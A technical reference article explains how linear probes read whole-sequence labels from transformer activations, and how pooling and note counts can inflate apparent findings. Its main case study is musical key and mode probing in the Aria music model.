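# Linear probes for whole-sequence labels: pooling, input statistics and controls

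## What a linear probe reads, and what musical key is

A linear probe is a small classifier that researchers train on the internal numbers of a neural network, keeping the network fixed, to test whether those numbers contain information about some property of the input. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) introduced the name in work on image networks and compared the probes to thermometers placed at many points at once. Researchers now apply the method to text, audio and music.

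In *Harmonic Representations in Symbolic Music Transformers are Localized and Controllable*, Silberschein, Wei and Rott Shaham (2026) fed Bach chorales (short four-part hymn settings) to Aria, a model that continues piano music, and trained probes to identify each chorale's key from the model's internal activations. If a probe does this well, Aria may have worked out the key while predicting the next note. But a chorale in C major contains many Cs, Es and Gs, so a person could often guess its key just by counting notes. If Aria's activations merely preserve those counts, the probe may be working out the key itself, and its score would reflect patterns in Bach's music more than anything Aria computed. Whether we can tell these explanations apart depends largely on how the experimenter reduced each piece to a single input for the probe, and on what other methods were tested on the same task.

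### Inside the model

Aria is a transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models. A transformer processes tokens, which are items from a fixed vocabulary. In text, a token is a word or part of a word. Aria represents each note as a group of tokens for its pitch, onset and duration. The model looks up each token in a table to get its embedding, which is a vector, or list, of d numbers. These embeddings, before any further processing, are layer 0.

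A stack of blocks follows, each with two parts. Attention moves information between positions in the sequence. A multi-layer perceptron (MLP) then transforms the vector at each position on its own. Both parts add their output to the vector that is already there. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the running total, which the field calls the residual stream, as the embedding plus everything the blocks have contributed so far:

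h(layer L) = h(layer 0) + sum over blocks 1 to L of (attention output + MLP output)

A token's embedding therefore stays in the sum at every depth unless a later block cancels it. The activation h_t is the vector at position t after a given layer.

Models trained to predict the next token have a causal mask, which limits attention at position t to positions 1 to t. At every layer, the activation at the first note of a chorale therefore depends on that note alone, and only the activation at the final position can depend on the entire piece. Some text models, such as BERT, have no causal mask, so the activation at any position can depend on the whole sequence.

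### The probe

A linear probe for K classes holds one weight vector w_c and one number b_c for each class c. Given an activation h, it predicts

ŷ = argmax over c of (w_c · h + b_c)

The dot product multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the products. The probe computes a score for each class and predicts the class with the highest score. With 24 musical keys and activations of 1,000 numbers, the probe has 24,024 numbers to learn.

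To train a linear probe, the experimenter runs labelled sequences through the model, stores the activations and converts the probe's scores into probabilities with the softmax function. Training leaves the model unchanged and adjusts the probe's weights to minimise cross-entropy, a penalty that grows as the probability assigned to the correct label shrinks. Alain and Bengio point out that this is a convex problem, so training cannot get stuck in a poor local solution.

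The probe is tested on sequences that were not used to train it, and the split has to run between whole sequences. If bars 3 and 4 of one chorale fall on opposite sides, the probe can score well by recognising the chorale. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026), which studies probes that flag cyberattack requests to Google's Gemini model, uses training, validation and test sets with no prompts in common. The validation set is used for choices such as which layer to read. Making those choices on the test set inflates the reported score.

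The classifier is kept linear because a more powerful one could compute the label from weaker clues, and its success would then be little evidence about the model. A linear probe can only multiply its inputs by weights and add the results. This restriction gives limited protection when the label is musical key, because finding a key from a tally of notes takes little more than a weighted sum.

### Many activations, one label

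Some labels are local, such as the part of speech of a word or the chord at a given moment. They belong to a single position, so the experimenter can read the activation there. A whole-sequence label, such as the topic of an article, the sentiment of a review or the key of a piece, belongs to the entire input.

A piece in C major may spend several bars in G major before returning to C. Silberschein and colleagues took one activation at the last token of each bar and paired it with the key of the whole chorale, so a G major bar in a C major chorale is still labelled C major.

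A sequence of T tokens yields T activations, and T differs from piece to piece. Concatenating them would give the probe inputs of varying length and an enormous number of weights. Alain and Bengio had the same problem with images, where a single probe's weights could take up gigabytes, and one of their solutions was to combine the numbers across image positions. Pooling means reducing many activations to one vector z, which replaces h in the probe's formula. Four pooling methods are common.

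Last-token reading keeps the final activation and drops the rest:

z = h_T

Mean pooling takes the plain average over positions:

z = (1/T) × (h_1 + h_2 + … + h_T)

A class token is an extra token that stands for no part of the input. The model's own training can shape its activation into a summary of the sequence, and the probe reads only that:

z = h_class

In a model without a causal mask, the class token usually goes at the front of the sequence. With a causal mask it would have to go at the end, because a token at the front can't attend to any of the tokens after it.

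Attention pooling takes a weighted average and learns the weights together with the probe. Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, use a version with one learned vector q:

z = a_1 h_1 + a_2 h_2 + … + a_T h_T, where a_t = exp(q · h_t) / (sum over all positions s of exp(q · h_s))

The weights are positive and add up to one. If q is all zeros, every weight equals 1/T and the result is mean pooling. If q picks out a feature that only a few positions have, the other positions get weights near zero. The final readout is linear, but the pooling step is not, because the weights depend on the activations. Kramár and colleagues first pass each activation through a small MLP, which lets the classifier do even more computation of its own.

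Mean pooling has a property that matters for everything that follows. Because the readout is linear, it makes no difference whether one averages first and scores afterwards or the other way round:

w · z + b = (1/T) × (w · h_1 + w · h_2 + … + w · h_T) + b

A token that occurs forty times contributes forty activations to the average, so the average can expose note counts even if no single activation holds them. Sarfati and colleagues recommend pooling, arguing that each activation carries only a compressed, filtered version of what came before and that combining positions recovers signal no single position retains. This helps in building the best possible detector, but it makes it harder to tell what the model computed, because the combining happens outside the model.

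### Musical key for readers who know no music

A piano keyboard repeats a pattern of twelve notes, and each repeat spans an octave. Notes an octave apart sound so alike that musicians give them the same name. A pitch class is the set of all notes that share a name, so every C on the keyboard belongs to the pitch class C. The twelve pitch classes go up from C, C sharp and D to B in steps of one semitone.

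Most Western pieces, from Bach to pop songs, mainly use seven of the twelve notes in an octave. One of the seven is the tonic, or home note, and melodies tend to come to rest on it. The mode determines the other six. In the major mode, the steps upward from the tonic are 2, 2, 1, 2, 2, 2 and 1 semitones, which gives the white notes of the piano when the tonic is C. In the basic form of the minor mode, the steps are 2, 1, 2, 2, 1, 2 and 2 semitones. A key is a tonic together with a mode, such as C major or A minor, so twelve tonics and two modes make 24 keys.

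Most confusion between keys involves relative or parallel keys. Relative keys are a major and a minor key with the same key signature, the marking at the start of a score that fixes the seven notes. C major and A minor both use the white notes of the piano, but the home note, or tonic, is C in the first and A in the second. Parallel keys are a major and a minor key with the same tonic but different notes. C major and C minor both have C as their tonic, but C minor in its basic form replaces E, A and B with the notes a semitone lower.

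The pitch-class histogram of a piece gives the share of its notes that fall in each of the twelve pitch classes. It ignores order, rhythm and octave. The first two lines of "Twinkle, Twinkle, Little Star" in C major contain fourteen notes: three Cs, three Gs, and two each of D, E, F and A. The histogram is 0.21 for C and G, 0.14 for D, E, F and A, and zero for the other six pitch classes.

That is enough to find the key. Lattner (2019), in *Modeling Musical Structure with Artificial Neural Networks*, describes a popular method based on key profiles, which are lists of twelve numbers expressing how strongly each pitch class belongs to a key. In the profile he takes from David Temperley, the values for C major include 5 for C, 4.5 for E and G, and 2 for F sharp. Shifting one major and one minor profile to each possible tonic yields 24 lists. The method multiplies each list by the histogram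 entry by entry, adds up the products, and picks the key with the highest total. For the tune above, C major scores 4.25, F major 4.14, A minor 3.71 and C minor 3.68. F major comes close because it differs from C major only in having B flat instead of B, and the tune contains neither.

The method has the same form as a linear probe, with the histogram as h, the profiles as w_c and every b_c set to zero. It can even separate relative keys to some extent. The profiles for C major and A minor differ most on G, which has a value of 4.5 in C major and 1.5 in A minor, because music in A minor often raises G to G sharp. A probe with access to something like the histogram can therefore predict key fairly well without relying on the model's later layers.

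### Recoverable, computed, used

A high probe score is commonly taken to support three different claims about the model, and they call for different evidence.

The weakest claim is that a linear readout of the activations can recover the label. A score on held-out pieces that clearly beats guessing is enough evidence for this. The finding is modest because, as Alain and Bengio point out, a theorem of information theory called the data processing inequality implies that a layer computed only from the layer before it cannot contain new information about the input. Any information about the key in a deep layer of Aria was already in the notes, but the layers can change its form. Alain and Bengio illustrate this by comparing a picture of a lion with a dump of raw bytes. The bytes contain more information, but only the picture is useful to a person who needs to spot the lion.

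The claim that the model computed the key is thus best understood to mean that its layers turned the notes into something from which the key is easier to read than it was before. A probe's score alone cannot establish this, because it does not show how easy the task was to begin with. The score has to be compared with that of the same kind of classifier on plain counts of the notes (an input baseline), or of the same probe on a copy of the network with random weights (an untrained-model control). Key is an awkward label for this purpose because a histogram of the notes already reveals much of it.

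To show that the model uses the key in its predictions, an experimenter has to change the activations and see whether the output changes. Probe accuracy is not enough because, as Belinkov (2021) explains in *Probing Classifiers*, the probe is trained separately from the model and its score does not involve the model's original task. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) compares probing with replacing activations in image transformers that count objects. In the last layer, probes read the count accurately from the objects' tokens, yet replacing those activations no longer affected the answer. In the middle layers, replacing them flipped the answer, although probes recovered little about the count. A low probe score therefore does not show that a layer is irrelevant.

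### What counts as a good score

Accuracy is the share of held-out examples that the probe classifies correctly. Belinkov imagines a probe that scores 87.8 and asks whether that is high or low. The usual first comparison is chance, the accuracy of guessing uniformly among the classes. Only 18 of the 24 keys occur in the chorales that Silberschein and colleagues used, so chance for identifying the key is 1 in 18, or 5.6%. Chance for telling major from minor is 50%.

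Chance accuracy, 1/K for K classes, is a weak baseline when some classes are more common than others. A classifier that ignores its input and always gives the most frequent label achieves the majority-class rate, which can be well above 1/K. For a separate experiment on cadences, the chord sequences that close a phrase, the same study drew 184 pairs of prompts from major chorales and 91 from minor ones. Always answering "major" on that mix would be right 67% of the time. The probes' examples need not have the same proportions, but the authors caution that their classes might be imbalanced. A mode probe with 70% accuracy would be 20 points above a 50% baseline but only 3 points above a 67% one. Balanced accuracy corrects for imbalance by averaging the accuracies within each class, so a constant answer scores 1/K. However, a probe that beats this baseline has only done better than a classifier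 that ignores the music, and its accuracy might still be explained by note counts.

For two-class labels, many papers instead report AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the chance that a randomly chosen positive example scores above a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking. If a probe for the minor mode scores two minor pieces 0.9 and 0.4, and three major pieces 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1, the minor piece scores higher in five of the six minor-major pairs, and the AUROC is 0.83. The guessing level stays at 0.5 however rare the positive class is, which makes AUROC easier to compare across datasets than accuracy. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so a probe with a high AUROC can still misclassify many pieces if the experimenter chooses a poor cut-off between the classes.

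## What averaging and last-token reading keep, in theory

Simple algebra shows that averaging token embeddings is a way of counting tokens, so note counts can account for a probe's score. Where no source is named, the derivations below are original to this reference and not published results.

### The average at layer 0 is a tally of tokens

As the previous section showed, a linear probe's score on the mean activation z is the average of its scores on the individual positions. Kramár and colleagues define their mean-pooled probe this way.

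At layer 0, w · h_t depends only on which token stands at position t. Let e_v be the embedding of token v, and f_v the share of positions that v occupies. Collecting equal tokens gives

z = sum over tokens v of f_v e_v = E f

where E is the matrix with the embeddings as its columns and f is the list of token frequencies. Some models also add a position vector to each embedding. The average then gains an extra term, but this term is the same for all sequences of the same length. Aria has no such term because models of its type (LLaMA) handle position inside attention. The probe's score becomes

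w · z + b = sum over tokens v of (w · e_v) f_v + b

This is a linear classifier on a histogram of tokens, with w · e_v as the weight of token v, so it uses only the model's embedding lookup table.

Training the probe sets w, which determines the token weights, so the probe may not be able to reach every set of token weights. It can reach every set if the embeddings are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. For example, a toy model might have twelve tokens, one for each pitch class, with a vector of 1,000 random numbers as each token's embedding. Twelve such vectors are practically always independent, so a probe on the averaged embeddings could compute any linear function of the pitch-class histogram, even if the model were untrained.

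Real vocabularies are larger. Aria's tokenizer merges a note's pitch and loudness into one token, according to *ImprovNet* (2025), which adapts the tokenizer for a system that improvises on piano music. *TASTE* (2026), a system that generates piano music from text, uses a similar format with twelve loudness levels. That would give up to 1,056 note tokens for the 88 keys of a piano, in addition to the onset and duration tokens. If a vocabulary has more tokens than the embedding has dimensions, the token embeddings cannot all be linearly independent.

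A weaker condition is enough. For each pitch class c, the probe needs one direction w_c such that w_c · e_v is 1 for every token v of that pitch class, in any octave and at any loudness, and 0 for all other tokens. Weighted sums of these twelve directions give any linear function of the pitch-class counts. If the embeddings meet the condition only approximately, the probe gets an approximate histogram.

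Results from text models suggest that an average can retain much of the information about which words occurred, even when the word vectors aren't linearly independent. In *Fine-grained Analysis of Sentence Embeddings Using Auxiliary Prediction Tasks*, Adi, Kermany and colleagues (2016) averaged word vectors of 100 to 1,000 dimensions. The vocabulary had 50,000 words, so the vectors were far from linearly independent. They then trained a classifier to tell from the average whether a given word occurred in the sentence. With 100 or 300 dimensions, the classifier did much better on the averages than on sentence vectors from a recurrent network, which reads words in order.

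The tally also covers note density as well as pitch. Aria's tokenizer inserts a marker every five seconds, so the share of markers in the average shows how dense the notes are. Pitch and duration sit in separate tokens, so the average shows how many Gs and how many long notes a piece has, but not whether the Gs were the long ones.

### The classic key-finder is a linear classifier

The Krumhansl–Schmuckler algorithm is the standard way to find a key from note counts. *Computational Features for Symbolic Melody Analysis* (2026) describes it as comparing a melody's pitch-class distribution with 24 key profiles using Pearson's correlation, then picking the key with the highest correlation. The profiles come from experiments in which listeners rated how well each note belonged to a key. The simpler method in the previous section only multiplied and added. A correlation also subtracts means and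 divides by standard deviations, but it still reduces to a linear score.

Write f_c for the share of pitch class c, p_kc for its value in the profile of key k, and m_k for the mean of that profile. The correlation is

r_k = sum over c of (f_c − 1/12)(p_kc − m_k) / (S × s_k)

where S is the length of the centred histogram (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) and s_k is the length of the centred profile. S is the same for all 24 keys, so dropping it leaves their ranking unchanged. The 1/12 drops out too, because the centred profile adds up to zero. This leaves

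key = argmax over k of sum over c of f_c × (p_kc − m_k) / s_k

which is again a linear probe. *Heaps' Law and Vocabulary Richness in the History of Classical Music Harmony* (2021) lists the profile values, from which the weights follow. For C major, they are 0.66 on C, 0.39 on G and −0.22 on F sharp. Some descriptions of key-finding come close to this form already. *Understanding the Algorithm Behind Audio Key Detection* (2025) uses a dot product between vectors of length one, followed by an argmax over the 24 keys.

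Together with the layer 0 result, this means that a linear probe on averaged token embeddings can run the Krumhansl–Schmuckler algorithm on note counts without any computation by the model. The average includes timing tokens as well as notes, but this shrinks all 24 scores by the same factor, so the highest-scoring key stays the same. Because the probe learns its weights from labelled pieces, it can also fit the corpus better than the listeners' ratings do.

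But the probe has the same weaknesses as counting. Gedizlioğlu and Erol give the example of a C major chord followed by a series of repeated Es, which the algorithm would presumably assign to E minor. In *What's Key for Key?*, Temperley (1999) proposed a remedy: splitting the piece into short segments and recording only whether each pitch class is present in each one. This requires knowing which notes occur close together, so a probe on the layer-0 average cannot reproduce it.

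### A melody in G major

Take this 16-note melody:

G B D G F♯ E D C B A G B A D F♯ G

It contains two F sharps and no F natural, and it ends on G. The scales of G major and C major differ only in that G major has F sharp where C major has F natural. Suppose the probe uses the simplest weights, 1 for a note in the key's scale and 0 for any other note. *Naive Dictionary On Musical Corpora* (2018) attributes profiles of this kind to a 1971 key-finder by Longuet-Higgins and Steedman.

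All sixteen notes belong to G major, so its score under averaging is 16/16 = 1. Fourteen belong to C major, which scores 14/16 = 0.875, so G major leads by 2/16 = 0.125. If the probe reads only the last note, a G, both keys score 1 and the difference is 0, because both scales contain G. Only the F sharps at positions 5 and 15 distinguish the two keys, and last-token reading at layer 0 leaves them out.

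G major and its relative minor, E minor, share all seven notes, so scale membership cannot separate them, but the Krumhansl–Schmuckler weights can. With those weights, the melody's correlation is 0.91 with G major, 0.75 with D major (the runner-up), 0.57 with E minor and 0.35 with C major.

With these weights, even the final G alone favours G major and G minor almost equally and puts both well ahead of C major. In music that usually ends on its tonic, a probe could therefore learn to predict the tonic from the last note. Quinn (2010) relied on this regularity in *Are Pitch-Class Profiles Really “Key for Key”?* when he trained a key-finder on Bach's chorales and took the last melody note of each one as its tonic. A probe on Aria could not use this shortcut at layer 0, because the last token of a note gives only its duration.

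### Why mode behaves differently

On a pitch-class histogram, a probe can find key more easily than mode (major or minor), even though there are 24 keys and only two modes.

Suppose a corpus is spread evenly over the twelve tonics, in the strict sense that it contains every piece in all twelve transpositions. Moving a piece up a semitone shifts its histogram by one place, with the last entry wrapping round to the front, and leaves its mode unchanged. A logistic probe, the two-class version of the linear probe, gets twelve weights w and a number b, and training minimises the cross-entropy. The best weights follow in four steps:

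1. Shifting the weights by one place changes the scores in the same way as shifting every histogram one place back. The corpus contains all the shifted histograms anyway, so the loss stays the same. All twelve shifted versions of w have equal loss.
2. Cross-entropy is convex in the weights, so the loss at the average of several weight vectors is no higher than the average of their losses. The average of the twelve shifted versions therefore does at least as well as w.
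3. In that average, every pitch class has the same weight, a.
4. The score is then a × (f_1 + … + f_12) + b = a + b, because the shares add up to one.

The best probe therefore gives every piece the same score, so its AUROC is 0.5. The usual penalty on large weights does not help, because it is also convex and treats all twelve pitch classes alike.

The musical reason is that the same note can be evidence for major or minor, depending on the tonic. E is the third note of both the C major and C sharp minor scales, so it is evidence for major if the tonic is C and for minor if the tonic is C sharp. Over all twelve tonics, these contributions cancel.

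The cancellation does not affect key, because the key label changes when the music is transposed, so each key can have its own shifted copy of a profile. The histogram also contains information about mode, since the Krumhansl–Schmuckler algorithm uses it to identify the key, and therefore the mode. However, the algorithm finds the mode by comparing the highest of twelve major scores with the highest of twelve minor ones, and taking a maximum is not a linear operation.

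Unequal key frequencies break the symmetry. If every piece in a corpus had C as its tonic, a positive weight on E and a negative weight on E flat would separate major from minor quite well. Real collections fall between equal key frequencies and a single tonic. The chorales that Silberschein and colleagues used cover 18 of the 24 keys, so the symmetry cannot hold exactly there, and a histogram might predict mode partly from which keys Bach preferred. Transposing every piece to all twelve tonics restores the balance. A linear readout of the pitch-class histogram then could not explain a mode score above chance, although other differences might, such as longer notes in minor pieces.

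### Above layer 0

Because the blocks only add to the embeddings, the average at layer L is

z(layer L) = E f + average over positions of everything the blocks have added

The histogram account is therefore exact only at layer 0. At later layers, a mean-pooled probe may still be using the layer-0 average E f, information the model has computed from context, or both.

Quinn's key-finder shows what the added part could contribute. It uses pairs of neighbouring chords, not pitch-class counts. A chord here is the set of notes sounding at one moment. Quinn found 3,353 types of pair in 349 chorales. For each type, the program learned from 314 of the chorales how often the first bass note falls on each step above the tonic. Given a new chorale, it starts with equal probabilities for the twelve tonics, multiplies them by the learned probabilities for each pair in turn and rescales them to add up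 to one. It found the right tonic in all 35 remaining chorales.

Quinn's program is again a linear classifier, apart from a step that lets older evidence fade. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so each tonic's score is a sum, with fixed weights, of how many times each chord pair occurs at each bass note. If attention in a music model wrote the previous chord into the activation of the current one, averaging those activations would count chord pairs, and a linear probe could then find the key much as Quinn's program does. Pooling would still do the counting and the probe the weighting, but the pairs would come from the model, because the layer-0 embeddings do not contain them.

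Averaging preserves such features predictably. In *Mechanistic Decomposition of Sentence Representations*, Tehenan, Natarajan and colleagues (2025) describe each activation as a sum of fixed directions, each multiplied by a strength that varies from token to token. The mean activation is then the same sum with each strength replaced by its average. They tested this description on models built to produce sentence vectors, using 20,000 English sentences. In the model they analysed most closely, directions linked to nouns, verbs and proper names contributed most to the average, and those linked to punctuation contributed far less.

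### What averaging loses and gains

At layer 0, the average loses all order because any rearrangement of the same tokens gives the same vector. A probe can still seem to recover order if word order in the data is predictable. Adi and colleagues gave a classifier an averaged sentence vector and the vectors of two words from the sentence, and trained it to predict which word came first. It was right 70% of the time, against 50% for guessing. Without the sentence vector, its accuracy dropped by only about three points, so most of its success came from the tendency of some English words to precede others. When they shuffled the sentences, accuracy fell to chance.

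Averaging discards changes of key along with order. Consider a 32-note melody whose middle sixteen notes are in G major and whose other notes are in C major. If it contains one F, two F sharps and otherwise only notes shared by both scales, the scale-membership score is 31/32 for G major and 30/32 for C major. The average favours G, although the melody begins and ends in C. *Diachronic Modeling of Tonal Coherence on the Tonnetz* (2026), a study of classical and popular music, notes the same problem in sonatas that spend much of their time in the key a fifth above the home key, which leaves their overall pitch content off-centre relative to the home tonic.

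Averaging weakens evidence most when the evidence is brief and the input is long. Suppose a probe for cyberattack requests gives 20 suspicious tokens a score of 5 each and every other token a score of −0.1. In a 200-token prompt, the average is (100 − 18) / 200 = 0.41, so the probe flags the prompt if the threshold is zero. In a 10,000-token prompt with the same 20 tokens, the average is (100 − 998) / 10,000 = −0.09, so the probe misses the request. Tehenan and colleagues make the related point that a feature that is moderately active throughout can have the same average as one that spikes once.

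Kramár and colleagues designed several probes to avoid this dilution. One takes the highest token score. Another takes the highest weighted average among sliding windows, which are ten tokens wide by default. In the example, a window inside the suspicious passage scores 5 however long the prompt is. But with a maximum, harmless tokens have more chances to score high in a longer input. A maximum would also be a poor choice for identifying a piece's key, because the evidence is spread over the whole piece and one stray F sharp does not change the key from C major to G major.

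For labels of that kind, averaging reduces noise. If the irrelevant variation in the scores is independent across positions, averaging T positions divides its standard deviation by the square root of T, so 100 positions reduce it tenfold. If each note of a G major melody has an independent 1 in 8 chance of being F sharp, a 16-note extract has a 12% chance of containing none, and a 64-note extract has about a 0.02% chance. Real notes are not independent, but short extracts do cause problems. *Engraving Oriented Joint Estimation of Pitch Spelling and Local and Global Keys* (2024) attributes the poor results of the Krumhansl–Schmuckler algorithm on one set of extracts to notes that did not represent the whole pieces.

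### How the average reveals sequence length

An average of word vectors can retain information about sentence length, even though averaging divides by the length T. Adi and colleagues, who had not expected this, sorted sentences of 5 to 70 words into eight length bins and trained a classifier to predict the bin from the averaged vectors. Accuracy ranged from 45% to 65%, depending on the number of dimensions, compared with 20% for always choosing the most common bin. Replacing every word with a random one lowered the accuracy only slightly, so the classifier did not depend mainly on words typical of long or short sentences.

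They traced the effect to the norm of the average, meaning its length as a vector. When the word vectors are centred roughly on zero, they point in different directions and partly cancel, and the cancellation becomes more complete as more vectors enter the average. For independent vectors with mean μ and total variance σ²,

expected squared norm of z = ‖μ‖² + σ² / T

If μ is zero, the average of 54 word vectors typically has a third of the norm of the average of 6. If μ is not zero, the norm levels off near ‖μ‖ as sequences get longer, so it varies most with length among short sequences, as Adi and colleagues observed.

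A strictly linear probe cannot compute a norm, because it only takes a weighted sum of the entries. It can still detect sequence length in other ways. Many models start every sequence with a special token, which makes up 1/T of the average, and a probe can read that share along a single direction. The average of the position vectors also changes with T. This matters when length is related to the label. If the minor-key pieces in a corpus were longer than the major-key ones, a mode probe could score above chance by measuring length. Scaling every pooled vector to the same norm would remove only part of the information about length.

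### What reaches the last token

Last-token reading starts from almost nothing. At layer 0, the final activation is the embedding of one token, and anything else it contains later must arrive through attention. Leaving out some technical details, the first attention step produces

h_T = e(last token) + sum over positions s of a_s × V e(token at s)

where the weights a_s are positive and add up to one, and V is a matrix that the model has learned. If all the weights equal 1/T, the sum is V E f, a transformed copy of the token tally. Last-token reading therefore doesn't rule out note counting as an explanation above layer 0. The difference is that the network itself did the averaging. Even this need not be a result of training, since attention in a network with small random weights is often close to uniform.

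The information a trained model moves to the last position depends on what the model has learned to predict. *Learning Representations through Token Prediction* (Wang, 2026) analyses models that compute the probability of each possible next token from the dot product between that token's vector and the current activation. The activation then acts as a set of coordinates for the distribution of the next token. Two pieces in different keys could therefore end in the same activation if the model predicts the same continuation for both. The analysis is idealised and concerns the activation from which the model makes its prediction. Activations in middle layers may also hold information that is used only at later positions.

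The choice of token therefore matters. In Aria's format, an onset token follows each pitch token, and knowing the key does little directly to help predict when a note starts. A duration token is usually followed by the next note's pitch, which the key does help predict. Silberschein and colleagues read the last token of each bar, which in this format would normally be a duration token and so a good place to probe for key. The last token of a finished piece may be a worse place, because only the end of the sequence remains to be predicted.

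Knowing the current key also helps next-token prediction more than knowing the home key, since a passage in G major uses F sharps whatever key the piece began in. Quinn's program gives less weight to older evidence, so its running estimate of the key closely followed Bach's key changes through a chorale. Quinn notes that reducing the weight of older evidence further makes the program respond more to each new pair of chords. A last-token probe trained on home-key labels may be reading a similar estimate. If so, its errors in passages that have moved to another key could occur even when the model tracks the music correctly.

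## Musical key probed in music models

Silberschein and colleagues trained a separate linear probe for each layer of Aria, using 3,176 activations from the last tokens of bars in the training chorales.

### Mode and key in Aria

Mode accuracy starts near 50% in the earliest layers, begins to climb around layer 4, peaks at 82.1% around layers 8 and 9, and then drops slightly. Key accuracy stays low through the middle layers, rises steeply from about layer 10 and reaches 65.5% at layer 15. The paper numbers the layers from 0 but doesn't specify whether layer 0 is the embeddings or the output of the first block.

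The team then merged the 18 keys in two ways and trained new probes. One merger groups keys by signature, so C major and A minor share a class, and the other groups them by tonic, so C major and C minor share a class. Chance accuracy differs between the four tasks, so the last column below rescales each peak as (accuracy − chance) / (100% − chance), calculated from the published accuracies.

| Label | Classes | Chance | Peak accuracy | Rescaled |
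|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mode | 2 | 50% | 82.1% | 64% |
| Key | 18 | 5.6% | 65.5% | 63% |
| Key signature | 9 | 11.1% | 83.4% | 81% |
| Tonic | 12 | 8.3% | 65.3% | 62% |

Silberschein and colleagues conclude that Aria first establishes a broad category, major or minor, and only later the specific tonal centre. They have good evidence for this. The mode and key curves come from the same activations and the same kind of probe, so a general improvement with depth would not explain why the mode score peaks while key is still hard to decode. The mode score also rises in roughly the layers where swapping activations between two versions of a chorale begins to change Aria's output.

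They also conclude that Aria places relative keys closer together than parallel keys. The full key probe mostly confuses relative keys, such as F major with D minor and B flat major with G minor, and merging each pair into one class removes most of the confusion. Their steering experiments are consistent with this, since steering Aria towards the parallel minor took a smaller intervention than steering it towards the relative minor.

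### Does mode come before key?

Class imbalance could inflate the mode score, but probes on the early layers scored near 50%, which suggests that the test bars were split roughly evenly between the two modes.

The amount of training data is a bigger concern. The 3,176 activations average 1,588 per mode but only 176 per key, and bars from the same chorale are not independent examples. The key probe may therefore need a stronger signal than the mode probe before its accuracy rises. Training the mode probe on only a few hundred bars would show whether its accuracy still rises early.

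On the other hand, note counts alone would not predict this order. As the previous section showed, a weighted sum of note counts can find the key but cannot separate major from minor in a corpus that uses every tonic equally. If the activation at the end of a bar held only these counts, key should be readable at least as early as mode. Instead, mode was readable before key, which suggests that Aria's middle layers compute something about mode beyond the note counts.

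That contribution might be modest. A bar is more likely to end on a major chord in a major chorale than in a minor one, so a probe could beat 50% by reading the type of the latest chord. Recognising a chord takes much less context than finding a key. To test this, an experimenter could score the mode probe only on bars that end on a major chord, which occur in chorales of both modes.

"Tonal centre" is also probably the wrong name for what the later layers add. The signature probe reaches 83.4% and the tonic probe only 65.3%. If the full key probe gets the signature right about as often as the signature probe does, it then picks the correct key within the relative pair about 79% of the time (65.5 / 83.4). That choice is between major and minor, and 79% is close to the mode probe's peak of 82%. On this reading, the later layers mainly add the set of seven notes to a distinction between major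 and minor that was already available, and the two together determine the tonic.

### Relative keys share their notes

Any classifier that works from note counts should confuse relative keys, which share all seven notes, more often than parallel keys, which share only four. The Krumhansl–Schmuckler profiles show the same pattern, with C major correlating at 0.65 with A minor and 0.51 with C minor. The geometry that Silberschein and colleagues found in Aria therefore also appears in a method with no neural network.

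They compared their probes only with chance, not with an input baseline, so their results do not show whether relative keys are any closer together in Aria than in the notes themselves. The useful comparison would be a classifier trained on the pitch-class histogram of all the notes up to the same bar line. If it makes the same mistakes as the probe, we learn little about Aria from the probe's confusion between relative keys.

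The home-key labels could also produce such errors. A chorale in C major is much more likely to move to A minor than to C minor. When Aria correctly represents a passage in A minor, the scoring counts that as a confusion between relative keys.

The comparison between the two mergers also has problems. The tonic probe scored slightly below the full key probe, but merging classes in a fixed set of predictions can never lower accuracy, because every correct answer stays correct. The score probably fell because the team trained a new probe for each grouping. The full probe has separate weights for C major and C minor, while the tonic probe needs a single set of weights that responds to both, even though their notes differ. This is less of a problem for relative pairs, because one set of weights can respond to the notes they share.

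The two groupings also merge different numbers of keys. Grouping by signature combines all 18 keys into nine pairs. Grouping by tonic gives 12 classes, six with both modes and six with a single key. Counting the full probe's existing errors by type would avoid both problems.

The rescaled column shows that unequal chance levels do not explain the gap between the groupings, so the probe does confuse relative keys. The paper attributes most of the full probe's errors to this confusion, but that may overstate its share, since grouping by signature cuts the error rate by only about half, from 34.5% to 16.6%.

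Simple statistics can also produce a musically sensible layout. *Emergent Tonal Structure in Learned Chord Embeddings* (2026) examines vectors for the 24 major and minor chords, learned from data on which chords occur together. Plotted in two dimensions, the vectors show signs of the circle of fifths, an ordering in which each chord's root lies seven semitones above the previous one (C, G, D and so on). The pattern was clearer in models trained with data augmentation (artificially varied examples). Finding a familiar structure from music theory in a model is therefore weak evidence that the model has analysed the harmony.

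### Why a late rise at one position is informative

Even without an input baseline, Aria's key curve shows at which layer the key becomes readable from the last token of a bar, because that token normally starts with no information about pitch. A probe on activations averaged over tokens would have the note counts from layer 0 onwards. It could therefore score well at layer 0, before Aria had done any computation, and a later gain would be harder to see.

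The late rise also counts against the simplest way note counts could reach the last token, which is through evenly spread attention in the first block. If that happened, a probe should be able to find the key within the first few layers. Perhaps the counts arrive early but are too faint for a probe with 3,176 examples to detect. In that case, the layers from 10 onwards still make the key easier to read, which is a modest form of computing it.

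Despite the late rise at this position, Aria's pitch tokens might carry key from an early layer. At the duration token, key is useful only for predicting the pitch of the next note, so attention might not copy it there until the later layers. Running the same probe on pitch tokens would show whether key appears earlier in them.

Another test would be to compare accuracy across bars, but Silberschein and colleagues give one accuracy for all bars together. Aria has processed only a handful of notes by the end of the first bar and nearly all of them near the end of a chorale, so accuracy should tend to rise with the bar number if the probe relies on accumulated note counts. If the probe follows the current key, accuracy should drop where the music leaves the home key and recover when it returns.

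### Scoring key in audio

Researchers who work with recordings usually report a weighted key score, also called the MIREX score after an evaluation campaign for music software. It gives partial credit for answers that are musically close:

score = correct + 0.5 × fifth + 0.3 × relative + 0.2 × parallel

Each term is the share of test pieces with that outcome. A fifth error has the right mode but a tonic seven semitones away, such as predicting G major for a piece in C major. In a relative or parallel error, the predicted key is the relative or parallel of the true key, as described earlier. All other errors score zero.

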